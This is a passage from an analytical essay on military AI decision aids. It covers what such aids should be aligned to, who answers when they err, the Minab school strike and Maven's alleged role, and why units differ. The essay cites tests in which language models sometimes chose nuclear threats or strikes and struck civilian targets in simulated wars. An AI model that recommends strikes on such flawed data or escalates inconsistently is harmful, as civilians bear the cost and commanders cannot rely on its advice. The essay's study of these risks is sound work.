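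It is weaker if the profile contains tendencies that the operator rejects. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the desires people have from the desires they want to act on. A medic may feel an urge to help comrades first and work hard to resist it. An assessment could record the urge but not the effort to resist it, and the aid would then act on an urge the medic was trying to control.

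The force could ask medics to read and sign their profiles. But few would sign a statement that they put comrades ahead of sicker prisoners. Once the builder has removed whatever medics won't sign, the aid reflects their principles more than their habits. The aid may be better as a result, but it may no longer predict what medics would do, which is what ITM set out to copy.

Even with a signed profile, not every recommendation is the medic's own. At the match rate GPT-4o reached in tests by Chen and colleagues, about one in five would go against the profile.

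### "I followed the protocol"

The argument for doctrine is that people with authority approved and published the standard before the event, so an inquiry can compare what happened with what should have happened. If SALT classifies casualty B as Immediate and the medic sends A instead, the departure from doctrine is clear and the medic has to give a reason.

A public standard can also give everyone an excuse. The medic followed the aid, the developer built what the force had specified, the approving officer relied on good test results, and the committee that wrote the protocol never saw B. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it.

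Defenders of protocols can reply that the responsibility moves to people who had time to think. SALT missed almost a third of the truly Immediate patients in the Milwaukee records. If a force adopts SALT knowing this, it can expect the policy to lead to some deaths like B's. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for B's death, but the people who adopted SALT should still be able to explain why they thought the alternatives were worse.

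For that to work, the force has to know who made the decision. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that a June 2026 presidential memorandum made assurance (ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars but didn't say which office was responsible for it. The Pentagon also requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release. An inquiry into an aid fielded under these policies might find that no one was responsible for asking what the aid was aligned to.

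### What a commander answers for

Command responsibility also has a narrower meaning in criminal law. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let stand the death sentence of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general charged with failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States is not a party to the treaty.

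Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the 2026 strike on a school at Minab in Iran, gives a stricter test, under which the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The statute applies that wording to civilian superiors. The difference matters because a decision aid's records could show what a military commander should have known.

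An operator's profile is one such record. If the force holds a profile scoring a medic at 0.9 for favouring their own unit, a commander who has seen it and still issues the aid can hardly claim to be surprised when prisoners keep waiting longest. Supporters of operator alignment could call this an advantage, since a commander can correct a recorded bias.

However, this form of liability requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If an aid misjudges B's chances and the medic reasonably follows it, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, although superiors can still remove the commander from the post. The question is simpler for an aid aligned to the commander's intent, because commanders answer directly for unlawful orders they give.

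### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced this idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can control it and predict its behavior. A machine that learns while in use may follow rules that neither its manufacturer nor its operator chose or could have foreseen. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible.

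Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and concluded that none of them could justly be blamed for a war crime the machine committed. He thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, so he argued that using such weapons would be unethical.

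With most decision aids, a person still chooses, so the gap seems smaller. It widens when a medic delegates and never sees the individual decisions. One reply is that whoever chooses to delegate to something unpredictable can answer for the risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue instead, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), that the crucial question is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate its design. On that view, a force owes B evidence that the aid met a proper standard, even if no one is to blame.

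The size of the responsibility gap depends partly on the alignment target, because Matthias's argument depends on unpredictability. Anyone who has learned SALT can predict many of a SALT aid's tags. Predicting what an operator-aligned aid will recommend requires knowing the profile, and if an intent is vague, even the person who wrote it may be unsure what the aid will recommend. Under every target, the aid's least predictable choices are those the target doesn't determine.

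### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish worried more about blaming the wrong person than about having no one to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when a complex automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

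One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

A medic could end up in the same position. In the ATRACT drone project, Lee and colleagues keep responsibility for triage with the medic, who must be able to explain how and why they acted on the drone's recommendations. That is reasonable if the medic can examine the casualty, but if the casualty is lying across open ground under fire, the medic may have nothing to check the recommendations against. Operator alignment could make this worse, because the developer can say the aid only did what the medic would have done.

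Sometimes, though, operators do have the time, information and authority to prevent a disaster, and fail to use them. Elish's idea doesn't excuse that failure. An inquiry has to establish what the operator in question could have known and done in the time available.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but satellite images show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016.

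Officials told reporters in March that a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces likely responsible and blamed outdated intelligence. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, which is well short of a conviction. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame. By late October the Pentagon had not published its full investigation.

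The use of AI in the wider campaign is better established. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A New York Times report, republished in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

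The claim that AI contributed to the strike on the school is still an allegation. In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who agreed. In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review who said that Maven had recommended the site, which military records still labelled a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. The two accounts are partly compatible, since people could have left an error in the database, Maven could have passed it on, and other people could have failed to check it.

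The public record doesn't identify who approved the strike. Under US doctrine, commanders decide what to hit. Cohen cites sources who say senior commanders rushing to provide targets bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN, July). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call.

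The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that in 2019 an analyst had flagged changes at the site using a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. It was unclear whether anyone had carried out target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence.

Lawyers disagree about what such failures would mean for individuals. An article in Just Security argues that if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school, the mistake falls well short of the intent that a war crime requires, and that dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, fits better. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. But the offence applies only to people in uniform, which leaves out civilian analysts and software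 engineers.

In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) argues that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. She wrote in March, before CNN's July report. If commanders did ignore explicit warnings, her argument is stronger, because they would have knowingly taken a risk. It would still be hard to show that they intended to hit civilians.

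On these accounts, the strike was mainly a failure of competence. Even an aid aligned to the law of war would have treated the building as a lawful target if its records listed it as a naval base. Alignment could still have affected how old a record could be before the aid stopped recommending a strike. Bo notes that systems of this kind can flag old data and prompt further checks. An aid tuned to a commander in a hurry might accept seven-year-old imagery, while one aligned to US targeting doctrine, which requires current data, should not. Nobody has published the settings Maven used.

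The case also shows why a human's approval may not settle who was responsible. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Checking each for ten minutes would take 167 hours of work, or seven people working for the full 24 hours. The lack of time is therefore partly the result of staffing decisions made well above the officer at the screen. Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

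### Following the aid or overriding it

A recommendation from software is not an order, so an operator who follows one can't claim to have been obeying a superior. An operator who was ordered to follow the aid could make that claim, but it wouldn't excuse an obviously unlawful act. Mistake of fact is usually a more useful defence. For an offence based on negligence, the mistaken belief must be both honest and reasonable. Following the aid looks more reasonable if the force has tested it, approved it for the task and trained people to rely on it. The defence weakens if the operator could see signs of an error, such as a playground in the target image or a casualty the aid rated "minor" who could hardly breathe.

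Evidence from civilian medicine suggests that blame also depends on whether the advice is standard. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients were harmed after an AI advised the doctor. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They did not similarly favour doctors who rejected advice to give non-standard care over those who accepted it. A court-martial panel of soldiers might judge differently.

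If the pattern holds for medics, a protocol-aligned aid protects those who follow it from blame, because its advice is the standard. It also gives them a reason to follow it when they shouldn't, since a medic who overrides it and loses the patient has to explain why they went against a recorded recommendation. The medic's best defense is a fact the aid lacked, such as that B couldn't sit upright.

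An operator-aligned aid gives the operator much less protection than a doctrine-aligned one. The aid's agreement is no sign that a choice was reasonable if the builder designed it to agree. Overriding the aid could even look suspicious, because a prosecutor could ask why the medic had departed from their own recorded values. If the medic had delegated the decision, the inquiry would focus on whether delegating was reasonable and whether the force had approved the aid for that use.

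### Records an inquiry would need

Whatever the aid is aligned to, investigators would need the facts it had and how old they were, its full ranking, the options it had removed, what the operator saw and for how long, and what the operator chose and why. They would also need the software version and the name of whoever approved it. What else they would need depends on what the aid is aligned to.

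| Alignment target | Additional records | What they would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Profile version, date measured, whether the operator had accepted it | Whether the aid reflected values the operator endorsed |
| The protocol | Edition in force, how the software handled its judgement questions | Whether the rule or the software was at fault |
| Commander's intent | Text in force, time of issue, higher commanders' intents | Whether the aid followed the current purpose |
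| Rules of engagement and the law | Rules in force, the fact behind each removed option | Whether a wrong rule or a wrong fact set the limits |
| Layered design | All of these, with the result at each step | Which layer decided the outcome |

With these records, investigators could rerun the case with one input changed. If A still ranks ahead of B after they set the medic's affiliation focus to zero, that preference did not decide the outcome. They would need an exact copy of the model as it was that day, and several runs if its answers vary. Lee and colleagues recommend change records that show what developers tested, who tested it, against which criteria, and what changed. Bo suggests blockchain-based audit trails, which would make later alterations easier to detect.

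The human's reasons are harder to record. Lee and colleagues warn against a double standard that demands full transparency from algorithms while tolerating unclear human decisions. But a medic under fire can't write out a full explanation, so a short voice note or an interview within a day may have to be enough.

A profile, unlike a protocol, depends on medics answering questions honestly. If they know that a prosecutor may one day read their answers, they have a reason to give the ones that sound best, which makes the profile less accurate. Promising to keep profiles out of court would encourage honesty, but it would also deny an inquiry the record of whose preference the aid followed.

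Good records are of little use to investigators who can't see them. Cohen's sources say Central Command restricted the interviews about Minab to a handful of officers, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation, under a general from outside the command, was meant to replace that review. Forces have good reasons to keep targeting data secret, but they can share it with cleared investigators who don't report to the commander under investigation.

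## Consistency across units

An operator-aligned aid gives different people different advice by design. The law and SALT both leave open whether to evacuate B or D. B, the prisoner with the chest wound, is more likely to survive surgery, but D, a soldier bleeding into the abdomen, will die sooner without it. Two medics facing this choice could each follow their own aid's advice and evacuate different casualties.

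### What goes wrong when units differ

Whether D lives would depend on which medic arrived, which has nothing to do with D's wound. *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, a survey of doctors in a Canadian hospital network, notes that uneven practice when resources are scarce can cause mistrust between carers and patients. Similarly, civilian drivers in a war zone can't learn how to approach a checkpoint safely if soldiers on the north road fire on cars travelling at a speed that soldiers on the south road tolerate.

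Triage can be consistent and still unfair, for example if 20 medics all put their own unit first. Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026), in *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, interviewed 14 military and 12 civilian physicians in Germany. All of them said that triage should never follow social criteria, although the military physicians described comradeship as a strain. By that standard, favouring a comrade is wrong even if every medic does it.

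Differences between units also cause practical trouble. A surgeon who receives casualties from two units can't tell whether the first casualty off the vehicle is the most urgent or the most likely to live, unless the surgeon knows both medics. A captain holding a bridge needs to know whether the company at the next crossing will wait for stragglers or destroy its bridge early. Having the same plan may matter more to the two companies than which plan they choose.

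### What uniformity costs

If every aid ranks the likelier survivor first, casualties like D never get the seat, whereas if each aid follows its medic and 30% of medics would put urgency first, such casualties get it 30% of the time. Where there is no right answer, spreading the losses may be fairer than always imposing them on the same kind of patient, though a force that wanted to spread them by chance could hold an open lottery instead.

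A common rule may also suit some situations badly. The physicians Seelig and colleagues interviewed saw mass-casualty events as unique and hard to generalise about. This is a better argument against crude rules than against shared ones, because an aid can adjust to different situations and still give every unit the same answer in the same situation.

Two other drawbacks are harder to avoid. When all units do the same thing, nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out, and an enemy who works out how one unit makes decisions also knows how the others do.

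### Disagreement and shared error

Suppose a share q of operators would choose one of two options, and their aids match them perfectly. Two randomly chosen units differ if the first picks that option and the second doesn't, or the reverse, so the probability is:

2q(1 − q)

When a case divides operators and 70% of them favor one option, two units whose aids follow their operators differ 42% of the time. The rate rises to 50% if operators are evenly split and falls to 18% if 90% agree. If doctrine settles four cases in five and a layered aid leaves the rest to the operator, a 70% majority means the units differ in 8.4% of all cases.

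A single doctrine-aligned aid removes the difference between units, but it makes them more likely to be wrong at the same time. Suppose there is a right answer and each of 20 units has a 30% chance of getting it wrong. The expected number of wrong units is six whether they err independently or all follow one rule. But the chance that all 20 are wrong is 30% if they follow one rule and almost zero if they err independently.

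| Outcome | Independent errors | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| No unit wrong | 0.08% | 70% |
| More than four wrong | 76% | 30% |
| More than eight wrong | 11% | 30% |
| All 20 wrong | About 1 in 29 billion | 30% |

Whether independent errors or a shared rule is worse depends on how many mistakes the rest of the force can absorb. If a field hospital can cope when up to eight units send the wrong patient, independent errors overwhelm it 11% of the time and a shared rule 30% of the time. If it can cope with only four, the shared rule is much safer. Variety among units protects a force only when it has enough spare capacity to absorb an ordinary number of errors. A shared error may also be easier to notice, and one correction fixes it everywhere.

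Real errors fall between the two columns. Medics who took the same course make some of the same mistakes, and 20 operator-aligned aids built on one language model would share its factual mistakes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a civilian study, had one model play a patient and ask another what to do. Each of 30 scenarios ran ten times, and in 26 the simulated patient chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. If an army gave each medic a personal profile, the aids might therefore differ in their values but not much in their errors.

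### How much trained people differ

Evidence from triage suggests that how much people disagree depends partly on how a protocol is written. SALT leaves two questions to judgement, and the three raters in *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* often disagreed. As the imagined event grew from 10 victims to 100, the raters put 27.8% more children in the mildest category, while the number they tagged Expectant stayed stable, so evidently their view of which injuries were minor changed more than their view of which were hopeless.

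START relies more than SALT on signs a responder can check. Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, had two disaster-medicine specialists apply START to 391 written casualties. The two agreed on 345 of them, for a kappa of 0.81. The comparison with SALT is rough because written cases are tidier than hospital records.

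High agreement can hide shared mistakes. *Validity and reliability of the South African Triage Scale in prehospital providers* found substantial agreement among ambulance crews (kappa 0.71), but 43% of the crews' triage scores were wrong. A written standard may also have little effect on what people do. In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, 168 American emergency physicians judged 30 written cases, and the national guidelines only weakly predicted which patients they would transfer to a trauma centre.

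The best experiment on the law of war concerns proportionality in attacks. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested legal and moral experts, military officers and members of the public. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 American and Israeli officers judged how much civilian harm was acceptable in two military scenarios. The experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but their answers did not converge. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all.

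A doctrine-aligned aid could make every unit weigh civilian lives against military advantage in the same way, but experts don't agree on what the weights should be. Amichai Cohen, who directs a national security programme at the Israel Democracy Institute, suggests focusing on the steps a force takes before an attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards. Using an aid to standardise those steps would be easier to defend than using it to standardise a number of acceptable deaths.

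Evidence on rules of engagement themselves is thinner. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* recounts a conference at which military legal advisers discussed soldiers who fired on a vehicle speeding towards a checkpoint. Some of the advisers thought self-defence was the proper legal basis for firing, a view the article rejects. This is an anecdote, and the advisers may have agreed that the soldiers could fire. But the legal basis affects how much force is lawful, so an aid's makers would have to settle which basis applies before they could encode the rule.

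### One doctrine, several answers

Giving every unit the same doctrine produces the same behaviour only if the software applies it the same way each time, and language models often don't. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios, varying the country and some of the wording. They asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the five options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these prompts. On 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

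At least four of the five answers agreed on 67% of the prompts, which makes it possible to estimate how often two units would get different advice. In the 24% of prompts with a four-to-one split, 40% of the possible pairs of answers differ. In the remaining 33%, at least 60% do. Two units that asked the same model the same question would therefore get different answers at least 29% of the time:

0.24 × 0.4 + 0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29

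That figure isn't far below the 42% for perfectly matched aids, although the two describe different kinds of choice. The models also had no doctrine to follow, and the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that allows some randomness. A builder could supply doctrine and reduce the randomness. It's also unclear whether people would be more consistent, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare.

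Removing the randomness from a model's output doesn't make its advice consistent across units, because two staff officers will rarely type the same words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked older models for advice in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Even with the randomness setting at zero, 20 prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently produced advice that differed in substance.

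Naming a protocol didn't guarantee consistency either. In 2023, Franc and colleagues had GPT-4 apply START to their 391 casualties, using nine prompts by different physicians and running each one ten times. The model chose the same colour all ten times for 49.3% of casualty-prompt pairs. It gave the same colour across all nine prompts for only 6.9% of casualties, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 72% depending on the prompt. Current models are far more capable, but an ordinary program that applied START's rules to the same measurements would have given each casualty the same colour all 90 times. This is another reason to use such a program wherever doctrine consists of fixed rules.

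Results also vary by supplier. Jensen and colleagues found that the share of escalation answers involving a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Under identical conditions in Drinkall's simulated wars, Gemini-2.5 chose an average of 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per run and LLaMA-3.1 chose 3.47. With 30 runs per model, this was the only clear difference in strike counts among the three models tested. Half of the available actions were violent, which may have raised all the totals.

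Different versions of an aid could have the same effect as different suppliers. If two brigades install an update a week apart, they may use different aids under the same name for that week. A force could test every version on the same few hundred cases, each reworded several ways, and hold back any update that changes too many answers. It would still have to check whether the answers were good. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

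### Coalitions

Allies often start with different rules. GPPi (2017), a think tank in Berlin, reports that American troops have understood self-defence and hostile intent more broadly than most European countries, where self-defence is rooted in domestic law. One investigator told GPPi that the American approach was "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. The narrower view also has drawbacks, as it can leave soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous threats or protect civilians. Officers' judgements of proportionality also vary by country. In the experiment on civilian harm, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

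A coalition could use one aid that recommends only what every member's rules permit. That might work for a planned air strike, where there is time to find another option, but at a checkpoint it would impose the narrowest view of self-defence on every soldier. A layered aid would be better, with each nation's law and rules setting the limits for its own troops and the coalition agreeing on a common intent. Each unit could then see what its neighbour's aid is allowed to recommend. The allies would also need common categories for handing over casualties, since a hospital that uses START has no equivalent of SALT's Expectant tag.

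Even describing these differences may be hard. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries.

Allies who share a model may get different advice, because the model's answer can depend on which country it is advising. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, the lowest rate of any country. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The two tests used different models and scenarios, so their results don't contradict each other, but a pattern found in one test may not hold in the next. Some variation by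 country is appropriate, since nuclear states have different doctrines.

### When the operator leaves

A profile leaves with its owner. If a medic goes home and the replacement comes from the same population, split 70 to 30, the aid's advice changes in 42% of contested cases. The unit, the vehicles and the orders are all the same, but the surgeon down the road has to learn a new set of habits. (One person's judgement can also change over time, which is a separate problem.)

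Until the newcomer has a profile, the protocol is easier to defend as the aid's default, since the newcomer has probably trained on it and can read it. The departed medic's values would be a poor choice because the newcomer never accepted them and may not know what they are.

A change of operator could even make the underlying model a poor choice. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to align three models with one physician's choices about which of two patients to see first. Changing the target slightly, to give priority to anyone with eye pain, greatly changed how the models ranked against each other. The test was too small to show which model is best for triage, but it suggests that the model that best fits an army's current medics may not best fit their successors.

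Doctrine-aligned aids also change when a manual or a model changes. A force can at least announce the date of the change and switch every unit at once, although the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models leaves little time for checking.

### Whether the aid is to blame

Units disagreed before they had decision aids. If operators split 70 to 30 on a decision, two chosen at random will disagree 42% of the time, and an aid matched perfectly to each operator leaves that rate unchanged. But the aid's profiles let commanders see and measure the disagreement. With attribute scores like those that Phillips and colleagues propose, a medical commander could learn that two companies would treat prisoners differently and retrain people before a prisoner died. The published scores are synthetic approximations of ten people's answers, so they illustrate the method but don't show how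 much real medics differ.

This is a good answer to the objection that operator-aligned aids create inconsistency. It is a weaker reason to build them, because a force could measure its medics and still give them all a protocol-aligned aid. Records of when each medic overrode that aid would show many of the same differences. Once a force measures a difference, it also becomes responsible for deciding whether to tolerate it.

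A shared aid would reduce disagreement even if people often ignored it. Suppose it recommends the option that 70% of medics already prefer, and the other 30% follow it half the time. Then 85% of units choose that option, and two randomly chosen units differ in 25.5% of contested cases instead of 42%.

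## Changes in the operator's judgement over time

A profile records how an operator chose on the day of the test. A medic tested in March may still be using the aid in November, after eight months of war, and may no longer choose the same way. Operator drift is any change in how an operator chooses after the test.

When the medic's choices change, the medic may only be exhausted or frightened, and will choose as before after a few nights' sleep. The medic's values may have changed for good, perhaps after a prisoner whose life the medic saved went on to kill a guard. The medic may be skipping a step in a procedure because the whole unit now skips it. Or the aid may have changed the medic's judgement through months of daily recommendations. An aid tuned to the operator should ignore the effects of exhaustion and perhaps follow a considered change of values. If it followed the unit's bad habit,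 it would entrench that habit, and if it followed a change it had caused, it would partly be copying itself.

### How stable the attributes are

Cohn and colleagues describe decision-maker attributes as stable traits. But they leave how profiles change over time to future research, and they report no test that measured the same people again months later. The first kidney-allocation experiments, by Boerstler and colleagues, lasted two weeks, which is too short to show how a deployment affects an operator's judgement.

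Older research gives the assumption some support. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of high-stakes moral decision-making, found adequate evidence that scores on the most widely used test, the Defining Issues Test, are stable over time. However, that test measures how developed a person's moral reasoning is. The review warns that it may not distinguish between morally mature people with different leanings, such as one who weighs outcomes and one who keeps to duties. ITM is meant to copy differences of this kind.

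### Sleep loss

The best evidence on temporary changes comes from a study of 71 Norwegian officer cadets. In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) gave the cadets five moral dilemmas, once when rested and once when short of sleep. The tired cadets reasoned much less from principle and much more from rules. Those who had relied most on principle when rested changed the most, and they also became more self-interested. Those who had relied on it least did not change.

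Part of that contrast may be a statistical artefact. A group chosen for high scores on one test includes some people who scored unusually well that day, and their scores would probably fall on a second test however well they slept. The tired soldiers' overall shift towards rules doesn't have this weakness, and it counts against the assumption that tired soldiers drift away from doctrine.

Tired operators may also overlook problems. In *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability* (Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik, 2013), 62 naval cadets prepared for two simulated missions, one of them after five days on about two and a half hours' sleep a day. Before each mission they had ten minutes to write down every moral and tactical problem that might arise. On average, they listed 2.96 moral and 4.70 tactical problems when rested, and 2.02 and 3.51 when tired. An operator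 who hasn't noticed that civilians may be near a target won't ask the aid about them, so the aid would have to raise such problems unprompted, whether it is aligned to the operator or to doctrine.

*The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007) tested 26 adults before and after two nights without sleep. They became slower to decide emotionally charged dilemmas, but not others. Some also became more willing to accept solutions that violated their own moral beliefs, though people with high emotional intelligence changed less. Killgore, one of the researchers, told the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that the results did not suggest a decline in the quality of people's moral beliefs. On that reading, the tired medic still has the same values but expresses them differently.

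Milder tiredness seems to have a smaller effect. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* found the same shift from principles to rules on a night-work schedule, but it was considerably smaller than among the Norwegian cadets. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, 60 students judged dilemmas more severely later in the same day but made the same choices. There is little evidence overall, and *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review, found few studies of ethical decisions to include.

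In its 2022 call, DARPA asked for an aid that would show a person's attributes in the same contexts as the person does. Taken literally, that would include reproducing the person's fatigue. A profile measured when a medic was rested would be more useful, because it could supply some of the judgement the medic loses when tired. This is one of the better arguments for aligning an aid to its operator, but it holds only if the aid doesn't learn from the choices the medic makes when tired.

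### Months of combat

In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team added questions about battlefield ethics to its survey of troops in Iraq. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reported that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade. Army rules forbade even physical contact during questioning. An accurate profile of many of these troops would have included views that the force prohibits.

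Reported behaviour was better than these attitudes might suggest. The figures below cover only soldiers and come from *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011).

| Reported at least once | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
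| Unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% |
| Unit "ignored" the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |

The two surveys questioned different soldiers, so the similar totals don't show that individuals stayed the same. In 2007, reported misconduct rose with time in deployment until about the ninth month, then fell. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and post-traumatic stress was not a significant predictor once they had accounted for combat. A force that wants to know whose judgement has changed should therefore look at how much combat people have experienced as well as how long they have been deployed.

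The same study suggests that such changes can be reversed. Seven to eight months into a 15-month tour, leaders in the brigade held 60- to 90-minute training discussions about film scenes, such as soldiers searching a village after a fight. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers reported damaging property unnecessarily, compared with 5.0% of 421 three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

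Warner and colleagues had no untrained brigade for comparison, and they surveyed different people before and after the training, so less intense fighting may explain part of the improvement. Soldiers may also have learned which answers their leaders wanted. But if even half of the change was real, attitudes relevant to how soldiers treat people can improve or worsen within months. None of the survey questions measured ITM's attributes, so the results don't show that those attributes change as easily.

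### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that their pilots had mistaken for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) that standing orders required fighter pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to a command officer aboard a nearby radar plane. That officer had the authority to stop the encounter. The F-15 pilots didn't do this, and a representative of the Air Force's accident board told GAO that doing so "may not have been common practice".

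In his book *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explains the accident partly by "practical drift", meaning "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". This drift can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the rule. A pilot might skip a radio call because the last fifty made no difference, and newcomers would copy the pilot. The shortcut does no harm until a day when the call would have mattered, so a unit's own experience is poor evidence that a shortcut is safe.

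Drift doesn't fully explain the case. About a week before the failure on 14 April, the director of air operations had reminded fighter pilots of the duty to report, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off an intercept. Officials from the operation told GAO that the failure came from a lack of discipline. Drift is a weaker explanation for neglecting a rule when a superior has just repeated it than when nobody mentions it.

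An aid that had learned from the pilots' habits might not have prompted them to call, while one aligned to the standing orders would have. But the written standard had gaps too. The accident board's chain of causes began with headquarters' failure to give clear guidance. The daily flight orders did not include the Black Hawks' flight times until after the accident, so an aid that relied on them could not have warned the pilots that friendly helicopters were due.

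### When the aid changes its user

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command post with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and picked one of five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save every civilian, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save every soldier, with about 4 million. They chose first without advice, again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

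The first recommendation changed the answers of 30 cadets, 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again, and 16 returned to their original answers. About a third of all cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they began, and only one ended up less protective.

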